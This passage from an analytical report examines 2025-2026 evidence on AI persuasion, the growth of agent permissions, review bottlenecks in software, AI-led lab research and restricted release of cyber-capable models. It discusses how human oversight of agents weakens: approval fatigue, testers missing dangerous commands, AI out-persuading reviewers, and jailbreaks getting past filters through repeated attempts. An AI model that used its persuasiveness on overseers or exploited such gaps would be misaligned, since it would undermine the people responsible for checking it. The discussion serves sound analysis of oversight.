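### A prediction about persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is stronger, but it addresses a slightly different question. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people over 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among participants who had chatted with an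 AI about something neutral.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies by vote, spent an average of eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers later invited them back for coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI systems still did better than every group.

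| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to people, depending on the group. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

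None of this quite tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. People give up nothing by changing their mind about a policy in a survey. They do give up something when they donate money, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier study that used donations, because people often give to charity willingly. That makes donations a poor test of whether an AI could get someone to do something dangerous. They raised this objection before the new results came out, so they didn't invent it to explain those results away. The new results don't contradict their prediction as worded. But anyone who took it to mean that AI wouldn't be much better than trained people at persuasion in general should now change their mind, at least for text conversations.

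They had supported the prediction by arguing that people's slowness is irrelevant in most areas, but in this study it seems to explain the AI's whole lead. Debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. They attribute the AI's usual advantage to supplying more information, faster.

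Greater persuasive skill in an experiment also may not change much outside it. In a 2025 guide to their essay on AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that AI had not manipulated elections in the way many people had predicted. Persuaders still have to get voters to talk to them, and most people don't spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger.

A manager who reviews an agent's proposals, however, has to read what it writes. The results for the slowed-down AI suggest that an easy precaution might be to limit the length of the agent's case for its own plan and make it wait between messages. The manager could still be persuaded, since an AI under those limits was as persuasive as a coached champion debater. A complicated plan also may not fit into 50 words. A manager accountable for a bad decision may be harder to persuade than a survey participant, but the experiments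 didn't test that.

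## 2025 and 2026: how much authority agents were given

The case for managing agents like employees assumes that people won't trust an AI system further than they would trust a person. Surveys and usage data from 2025 and 2026 test this only indirectly, because they don't compare what the same employer lets a clerk and an agent do unchecked. Employers also trust their staff quite a lot. A programmer doesn't ask a manager before typing each command, so a firm that lets an agent run commands without approval may only be treating it like its other programmers. The firm would be trusting the agent further than a person if, for example, it gave the agent all the access on its first day that an employee had built up over ten years.

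### What decision-makers said

Survey responses suggest that AI agents gained authority quickly in the year to October 2026. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. The figure doesn't measure how much those approvals mattered, because a firm whose agent can now reset a forgotten password counts as much as one whose agent can close customers' accounts. Roughly three in ten organisations would let an agent run a security investigation or change a live system without anyone checking its work.

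Of the respondents, 84% said they could see how AI accesses data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. So at least 35% claimed visibility without being able to audit everything. An employer who stops approving an employee's actions in advance can still audit them afterwards, but about half of these organisations couldn't fully do that with their agents.

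Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. But when asked for their two main controls, only a quarter chose explicitly defining what an agent may do, which came last. Instructions and constraints built into the AI system ranked near the top, although an agent can fail to follow them. The ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because respondents could choose only two controls and may have left out others their organisations use.

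Help Net Security doesn't say who commissioned the survey. The likely sponsor is Illumio, because the only person quoted is one of its vice-presidents, Raghu Nandakumara. Illumio sells software that restricts which computers can connect to one another, so it benefits if readers conclude that they have neglected such limits. A sponsor can choose the questions and which results to publicise, although Illumio's interest is no reason to think the answers are false. The gap between the 84% and the 49% is probably more reliable than either figure alone, because the same people answered both questions.

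*New Cequence & EMA Research* (Cequence Security, 2026) found an even wider gap. In its survey, 94% of IT and security leaders were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% set agents up with least privilege. Cequence sells protection for AI agents, so it has much the same commercial interest as Illumio.

### Sharing data with an imagined assistant

Members of the public also grant authority to AI. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the United States, 203 of whom gave valid answers. Participants imagined training a personal assistant. The scenario was set in 2049, according to *PrivacySIM* (2026), a later paper that describes the same study. In 20 questions, participants decided whether the assistant could share some of the user's data with an app to complete a task. They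 could agree always or just this once, or refuse just this once or forever. Five questions included data that the task didn't need, and all 20 carried a warning that the assistant or the apps might collect too much.

About 95% of participants chose "always share" at least once. This is weak evidence of recklessness, because someone who picked it at random only 14% of the time would have a 95% chance of picking it at least once in 20 questions. The averages are more informative, and they depend heavily on the subject.

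| Subject | "Always share" (% of decisions) | "Never share" (% of decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6 | 2.9 |
| Health and fitness | 48.9 | 7.7 |
| Shopping | 32.2 | 12.0 |
| Finance | 22.2 | 16.9 |
| All eight subjects | 33.8 | 10.7 |

People were more careful with money than with films, but even in finance they chose permanent permission more often than permanent refusal. Ninety-seven percent of participants shared at least one piece of data that the task didn't need. When they wrongly believed that a piece of data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. They also withheld Social Security numbers in about 46% of the cases where the task required them.

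The participants risked nothing because no real assistant received their data, and this may have made them more willing to share. On the other hand, Wu and colleagues asked about privacy at the start to make people more cautious. The study covers only data sharing, and people might be much slower to let an assistant spend their money. Wu and colleagues also didn't ask participants what they would have told a human assistant.

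### What programmers did

Coding agents provide evidence of what people do when the consequences are real. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and the share rose steadily with experience. Growing trust could explain the rise, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cautions that some users may simply have adjusted the default to their preferences as they got to know the product.

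Anthropic's study also gives some support to those who expect AI's influence to stay limited. It suggests that users give models less freedom than the models can handle, as we would expect if people extend trust in stages. However, Anthropic probably earns more when users delegate more, so it has an interest in telling them they are too cautious.

In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the approval prompts switched off. It also reported that 62% of users had at some point either switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval, and that share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week.

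Anthropic then changed the default. From 14 August, new sessions on most of its individual and team plans ran in "auto mode", in which an automatic check blocks actions that look dangerous and allows the rest. In October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Users can switch back, but those who never open the settings now give the agent freedom that they previously had to choose to grant. Lee's argument relies on people deciding how much authority to grant, but Anthropic made much of that decision for them. Enterprise customers still had to opt in at first, though Anthropic planned to change their default too.

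A colleague wouldn't have to ask before each command either, so these figures don't show that programmers trust Claude more than they trust a colleague. The figures may also be a poor guide to other jobs. The Decoder reports that agents are still rare outside software development, where people can often test the work and undo mistakes.

### Why authority tends to grow

Approving requests is tiresome, which is why Lee gave Claude Code blanket permission for many commands. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A careful reviewer would do the same if 97% of the requests were safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic also had an outside firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the firm replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused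 it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than someone with something to lose. Anthropic, whose automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, was also using the result to justify its new default. Still, critics of constant approval had predicted the decline during a session.

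Users seem to pay more attention when they have something meaningful to judge. They reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections may be about taste rather than safety, but the difference supports Lee's advice to review whole pieces of work instead of single commands.

Narrow permissions are also hard to specify. Least privilege requires someone to know in advance which permissions a task needs, but Wu and colleagues point out that this often becomes clear only as the agent works. Suppose the accounts agent can open only the folder of supplier bills. One bill doesn't match the agreed price, so the agent needs the contract, and then the email in which the supplier changed the price. The manager can respond to each request separately or give the agent access to the whole drive. Nandakumara says organisations tend to plan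 to tighten the limits once they understand the agent better, but rarely do.

Rules can also be much broader than they look. According to Anthropic, 5% of users allow any command, and another 43% have rules such as one that lets the agent run any Python program. A Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger, so these rules are nearly as broad as allowing any command. Auto mode ignores such rules.

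Wu and colleagues propose letting software make these decisions. Their model uses a person's earlier answers and those of similar people to predict what that person would choose, and it was right 85.1% of the time. This would save a lot of interruptions, but even correct predictions could lead to oversharing, because the people the model imitates often shared more than they needed to.

The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it use somebody else's. In a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals, described in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 31% said their organisations let agents operate under a human user's identity. Most said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for a person or another system. This can include privileges an employee accumulated over years, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data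 after their work is done* (2026). On paper, such an agent has no more authority than a person does, but few employers would give a temporary worker all those privileges for an afternoon's work.

Organisations are also slow to take access away. Unlike a missing permission, an unnecessary one doesn't stop work, so nobody complains until something goes wrong. An agent that gained five permissions a month and never lost any would have 60 after a year, even if it used only the latest five. Help Net Security reports that in a survey for the security company Delinea, 42% of IT and security leaders said they had no automatic way to remove an AI system's access when a session ended.

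Arrakis Security analysed thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks, according to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026). About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days, yet they kept their credentials and connections. A few may have been waiting for a quarterly job, but that can't explain a gap of 180 days. Arrakis sells security, and its customers may not be typical, but it examined the agents directly instead of relying on what managers believe about their own systems, which makes this better evidence.

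### Who answers for the agent

Deterrence has to work on the people responsible for an agent, and Nandakumara thinks financial services are furthest ahead in naming them. He says the Australian regulator APRA expects a named person to be accountable for the results of AI, and that the same is expected under the UK's senior managers regime, which makes individual executives answerable for parts of a financial firm. An executive who is named as accountable has a good reason to ask what an agent can access before approving it.

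Responsibility is much less clear elsewhere. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can't identify actions taken by AI agents* reports that respondents to the January survey disagreed about who is responsible when an agent does something unwanted. Of the respondents, 28% said security or IT, 25% said development or engineering, and 18% said business or product owners, while 15% weren't sure. ITPro also reports that 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's. According to ITPro, the security company Aembit commissioned the January survey from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. In another survey from the Alliance, only 15% of organisations said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

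The security company Trellix surveyed 600 chief information security officers, the executives in charge of protecting a company's systems. According to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026), 92% said their accountability for incidents involving insiders had grown that year, and 69% worried about their own liability. Much as Lee would recommend, 78% already counted AI agents and other machine accounts as insiders. But fear of liability can limit an agent's authority only if the liable person can refuse to grant that authority. Nandakumara says security teams often end up responsible for business decisions by default because nobody else has been named.

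The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes technical standards and guidance, began a project on identifying AI agents and controlling their access in February 2026 with a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. On 27 August it published *Back to the Future*, a blog post arguing that agents need a strong system of identity. @IT's Japanese summary, *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, lists the post's main warnings. If an agent logs in as its user, it is hard to tell who did what. Access keys that stay valid for a long time are dangerous if they leak. Users who receive frequent approval requests may start to accept them by reflex.

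NIST suggests that people agree in advance on what an agent may do, instead of constantly approving its actions. Its post gives the example of a "flight plan", with a separate mechanism that stops the agent if it departs from the plan. The accounts agent's plan might let it read this month's bills and prepare payments to existing suppliers until Friday. The manager would approve the plan once and hear from the agent again only if it needed something else. This reduces tiresome requests, but somebody still has to write a plan that is broad enough to be useful and narrow enough to offer protection.

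On 27 October, NIST followed this with Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains that, under the ten tenets, every agent would have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access would be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions would be recorded in a log it can't alter. These are sensible answers to the problems in the surveys, but they come from a blog post, and no firm has to follow them. NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology don't yet fully meet every tenet.

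### Cheap mistakes and expensive ones

The premise that people won't trust AI further than they would trust a person is weak for low-stakes work. Organisations leave idle agents with working access and let new agents inherit privileges from experienced staff, often without knowing who is responsible for the agents. They would probably be stricter with a new employee. Some of this is reasonable, because a badly chosen film does very little harm, and checking each choice would be more trouble than the mistake.

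People are more cautious when mistakes can do more damage. Darktrace, which sells AI for detecting cyberattacks, asked security professionals how much freedom AI had in their security operations centres, the teams that watch for attacks and respond to them. Only 14% let it act independently, 70% required human approval, and 13% let it only make recommendations. In Strike48's *Agentic Security Survey* (2026), 84% of 100 security leaders agreed that agents should do the first-line work in these centres, but only 22% were ready to automate it fully. Both companies would presumably like customers to trust AI more, so they have little reason to exaggerate this caution.

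The Darktrace figures are compatible with the finding that 70% of organisations had given up some approvals, since a firm can drop minor approvals and keep the important ones. Darktrace also found that executives were more likely than other staff to think their AI acted autonomously, so surveys of decision-makers may overstate how much authority agents have. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies advise organisations to start agents on low-risk tasks and keep people involved in high-risk actions, according to Enterprise Security Tech.

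So the premise mostly holds for high-stakes work, at least as a description of policy, though it is less clear that practice matches. Delinea's respondents reported some of the lowest levels of enforcement in the systems that companies use to build and release software, even though those systems can affect every customer at once. An approval rule also protects a firm only if the approver notices what is wrong. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but its testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands, even early in a session.

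## 2025 and 2026: how much of the extra work reached the world

AI agents gained authority in 2025 and 2026 and became able to finish much longer pieces of work. If people's caution and slow checking limit AI's impact, its effects should have grown more slowly than its capability. Most available figures fit this, but effects can lag for other reasons, such as customers not wanting the extra work.

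METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures capability by *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. At a 50% success rate, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes. METR later corrected its method, which lowered some recent values by up to 20%. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

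In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) later put the doubling time at roughly four months. Doubling every 89 days means 17-fold growth in a year, compared with 8-fold for doubling every four months. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated from the January data that horizons were growing about 10-fold a year and predicted that the pace would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

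It will be hard to tell from this measure whether that happens. METR acknowledged in February 2026 that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A 50% success rate is also far too low for most employers, since somebody has to find out which tasks failed.

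The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one scale, so it depends less on any one set of tasks. According to Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes it, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models that reason through a problem before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year.

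The most dramatic figures on AI's effects are developers' revenues. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026), and was above $40 billion by August 2026, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic's topped $65 billion, according to a single unnamed source cited in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

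AI use has spread more slowly. In *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on profit before interest and tax stayed at 37%.

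| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: task length at 50% success | 214 minutes (August 2025) | At least 16 hours (March 2026) | METR |
| Capability: best score on Epoch's index | 150 (August 2025) | 167 (September 2026) | Epoch AI |
| Effect: OpenAI's annualised revenue | Over $20 billion (2025) | Over $40 billion (August 2026) | Sherwood News, The Business Times |
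| Effect: US firms using AI | 18% | 22% (eight months later, reported August 2026) | Minneapolis Fed |
| Effect: large firms scaling up agents | 27% (2025) | 40% (2026) | McKinsey |
| Effect: firms reporting any effect on profit | 37% (2025) | 37% (2026) | McKinsey |

The rows use different units, so we can't subtract one from another to measure how far effects lag behind capability. Some rows also don't show growth within a firm. The Minneapolis figure counts a firm once, whether one employee tries a chatbot or a thousand agents do its accounts. A firm whose gain from AI grew from 1% of its profit to 5% would count toward McKinsey's 37% both times. OpenAI's revenue roughly doubled, so at least one effect has grown quickly. But revenue measures what customers spend on AI, which may be very different from how much they benefit from it.

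### A company that tried to double its output

Software is a good place to look for the missing effects because programmers leave a record of each step. They usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the main version of the program. Researchers can therefore count how many changes programmers submit and how many get merged.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Active developers each wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in the first four months of 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The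 share that eventually merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%.

AI probably caused only part of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after first using AI. To account for other changes that month, they used coworkers whose AI use had not changed as a comparison. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. The later part is less certain, because a developer who writes more code for some other reason will also use the tools more.

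The estimate also depends on the statistical method. Two alternatives, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time. They may be right, but their data support the direction of the effect much better than its size.

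The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. The extra pull requests included many new features and bug fixes as well as routine maintenance.

Average spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Part of the increase in spending reflects a switch from another tool, Cursor, whose cost the figures leave out. Still, the figures show that an AI developer's revenue can grow much faster than its customers' output.

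Reviewing changed more than writing did. The company's pull requests rose 3.1 times and its reviewers only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer about doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while about half still got a human approval without comment. These figures imply that the number of pull requests with no human review grew roughly ninefold.

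Automated reviewers took over much of this work, going from covering about 19% of pull requests at first to 84% by the end. Late in the period, the company also began approving some changes automatically. It had the same problem as the accounts manager who can check only 80 payments a day, and it responded partly by no longer requiring a person to check every change.

This caused no obvious collapse in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix after an AI-written change than to open a new feature. However, these measures would miss a security flaw that nobody had found yet, or code that will be hard to maintain in three years. The company had given its engineers unlimited AI budgets and had many new projects, where the gains were largest. In code collections from before 2022, the estimated gain was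 only 12% and not statistically significant. He and colleagues therefore regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

### From written code to used software

A merged change doesn't affect customers until the company releases it, and He and colleagues did not measure releases. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured them using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used such tools, and compared their later activity.

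The table shows the estimated combined effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish. A *commit* is a saved set of related changes, and a *release* is a numbered version of a program that its developers have packaged for use.

| Stage | Output after adoption, compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
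| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180% rise in commits came with only a 30% rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues fitted these results to a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. That is even lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed for most of their results. At 0.25, with two equally important inputs as in the earlier formula, an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%.

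This supports the view that human steps hold software back, but it isn't independent proof. The model assumes that human effort is the other input to each stage, so any fall from one stage to the next appears as a low elasticity, whatever caused it.

Using matches from a year earlier keeps AI users out of the comparison group, but any other change during that year could look like an effect of AI. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. They relied mainly on public projects, which leaves out most of the software companies write for themselves.

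They also looked at four places where people download software. The number of new apps accelerated sharply on the Apple App Store and the Chrome Web Store from mid-2025, grew more mildly on the Google Play Store and changed little on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, judging by ratings or downloads, did not increase on any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience.

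### Whether review is to blame

The flat use of new apps suggests that human review doesn't explain the whole gap. An app in a store has already passed whatever review its developers and the store required. If nobody downloads it, either it isn't good enough, people haven't found it, or they already have an app for the job. Demirer and colleagues say their data can't distinguish poor quality from slow discovery.

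People also have limited time to spend on apps. Suppose everyone who wants a calorie counter already has one, and AI then makes it possible to build 50 more. Even if all 50 are excellent, most of their users will have to come from existing apps. Demirer and colleagues considered whether people benefit by switching to apps that suit them better, but found little support for this because so many new apps attracted almost no users.

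The earlier drop, from 2.5 times as many pull requests to 1.3 times as many releases, could have more to do with review. But teams might also be putting more changes into each release instead of releasing more often. This would be consistent with the table, where lines of code per release rose about 13-fold. Some of those lines are probably unnecessary, because AI can use more code than a person would to do the same thing. The increase in what users received may therefore be larger than the increase in releases, but it is almost certainly smaller than the increase in lines of code.

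Many open-source projects have hardly any review that could delay changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little stake in the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Something other than review must therefore limit how much those projects change the world.

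A study by He and colleagues offers the best evidence that review can be a bottleneck. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from a first human review to a merge, after adjusting for size, author and month. Yet the company still met its target by checking less. More code thus puts pressure on human review, but a firm may relieve that pressure by requiring less of it. The study doesn't show how much better the company's product became, or whether more reviewers would have improved it further.

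MIT Sloan quotes Demirer advising firms to look at where people spend too much of their time and see how AI can help there. This is sensible advice for a company whose changes are waiting in a queue, but it will be less useful to one whose customers don't want the changes.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

A very large software project may need little of a person's time. One engineer supervised a port of Bun, a program for running JavaScript code, that covered 535,496 lines in 11 days. Porting means rewriting a program to work in another programming language or on another kind of machine. At a brisk 500 lines an hour, reading all of it once would take more than 1,000 hours, so one person could not have reviewed every line in that time.

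Porting suits this kind of supervision unusually well. The old program shows what the new one should do, so software can run both and compare the results. The engineer then has to judge whether the tests are good enough and investigate the cases that fail, which is much less work than reading all the code. A company designing a new product has no old version to compare with, and tests can't establish whether people will want it.

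The port is also a weaker counterexample to Demirer and colleagues than it seems, because by their measures it could count as half a million lines of code but only one release. A perfect port may give users no new features, although it might make the program faster or easier to maintain. For example, Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports Anthropic's claim that a service its model helped rewrite in another language started about 26 times faster.

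Anthropic has since described a project with no old version to copy, as reported in Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). An Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 agents, which wrote, tested and reviewed the code over eight days. The prototype starts up on a laptop and has a login screen, windows and file storage.

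This is impressive if the account is accurate, but Anthropic chose the demonstration and had a model to sell. In May 2026, after a similar claim about Google's agents, Narayanan, Kapoor and three co-authors published an essay on the importance of independent evaluation. A prototype is also very far from an operating system that a hospital would install. Someone would have to make it work with thousands of devices, persuade other companies to write programs for it and promise to fix it for years. The agents might do much of that work, but they can't make the hospital trust the result.

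These projects do show that line-by-line human review doesn't have to limit how much code an organisation produces. An organisation that accepts tests or other agents' reviews instead can move much faster, though the reviewing agents may miss the same mistakes as the agents that wrote the code.

### AI research inside the laboratories

If outsiders' distrust is the main limit, AI should speed up work most where no outsider has to agree. AI research comes closest to this, because a laboratory can use a model on its own code and computers before any customer has seen it. The people who decide what the model may do also know it well and gain a lot if it works, though they sometimes refuse permission, as when OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026.

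Anthropic reports a very fast rise in the share of this work done by AI. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings and may benefit from appearing to be ahead, so the figures deserve some caution.

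In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to intervene.

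GPT-6.2 Astra, a later OpenAI model, was the company's first public release to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. The tests, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, include finding out why real OpenAI experiments had failed, making a calculation run faster on an OpenAI chip, and training a small language model in less time. They measure capability on separate tasks, so a model could do very well on them without speeding up OpenAI's overall research much.

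The speedup of the whole laboratory is more relevant. Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its research speed. But in November 2026, a few days before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR published an estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3 times. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* reported this as roughly a doubling, with many uncertainties.

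In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) argued that after METR's report, Anthropic could not confidently deny a large acceleration. He acknowledged that the 1.9 estimate was for a more advanced internal model than Mythos 5.2, but thought the two models were reasonably close. His objection seems fair, because a best guess of 1.9, with a range reaching 3, is compatible with a doubling of research speed, though it doesn't establish one.

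Even a speed-up of 1.9 is small when AI writes 80% of the code. By the earlier formula, a laboratory would get that speed-up if AI did about half of the original work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. A factor of 3 would leave people with a third of the original work. In practice, some of the remaining delay comes from waiting for experiments to run, and trusting models more would not give researchers more chips.

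They also have to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases are far too few to establish what agents can't do, especially since models keep improving, but they suggest why a laboratory's share of AI-written code can rise much faster than its rate of discovery.

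AI developers have also had to decide how closely to check this code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, 179 of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis gave contributors more equal weight. For "fleet operators", whose work showed the most automation, the review rate fell below 30%. But it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before they had agents, so some of the difference between them and other contributors reflects who they are. Public code may be a poor guide to what a laboratory does with its most important private systems.

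If AI has greatly accelerated research, capabilities should eventually improve faster too, but Epoch's index doesn't clearly show this yet. The best score rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, close to the trend of 14 points a year since 2024. This is weak evidence against a large acceleration, because faster research may take months to produce a better model, and further progress may need more research than before. Anthropic's models have recently improved faster on the index, but Mowshowitz points out that the company may have been catching up with OpenAI.

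## 2026: limiting who may use the strongest models

The limits described so far protect an organisation from its own AI agents, but not from a criminal who uses the same model to attack it from outside. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI tried to prevent such attacks by restricting who could use their strongest models, and what those models would do for everyone else. Their main worry was hacking. A model that can find a flaw in a program is useful both to someone who wants to fix it and to someone who wants to exploit it, and the two may ask for help in the same words.

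### How a developer can restrict a model

In a *staged release*, a developer starts with a few users and adds others as it learns how they use the model. It can verify users by asking who they are and what they want the model for, and it can train the model to refuse some requests. Because users sometimes find wording that gets past a refusal (a "jailbreak"), developers also add *classifiers*, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones.

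The developer can also limit what customers can do with a model. Anthropic's Claude Security scans a customer's code with a Mythos model and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't prompt the model during the scan, so they can't ask it how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access to a model poses the greatest risk.

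All of these restrictions depend on the developer controlling access to the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without filters and retrain it to refuse less.

Filters also block far more innocent people than attackers, because attackers are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million sessions come from attackers, and a filter blocks 99% of those and 4% of the rest. It blocks 99 attackers' sessions and about 40,000 others, so only about one in 400 blocked sessions comes from an attacker. Verification reduces these mistaken blocks, because the developer can loosen the filter for people who have shown that they do security work.

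Even a very good filter may fail against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic thinks preventing every jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make jailbreaks slow and difficult enough that it can catch people before they use one at scale.

Verification also restores some of the deterrence that a firm loses when it replaces a clerk with an agent, because it identifies the person using the model. A researcher who has shown Anthropic a passport has a good reason not to attack a bank from the same account. Verification helps less against someone who steals a verified user's login.

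### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model showed that AI could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it had already found thousands of serious ones. One was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash any computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

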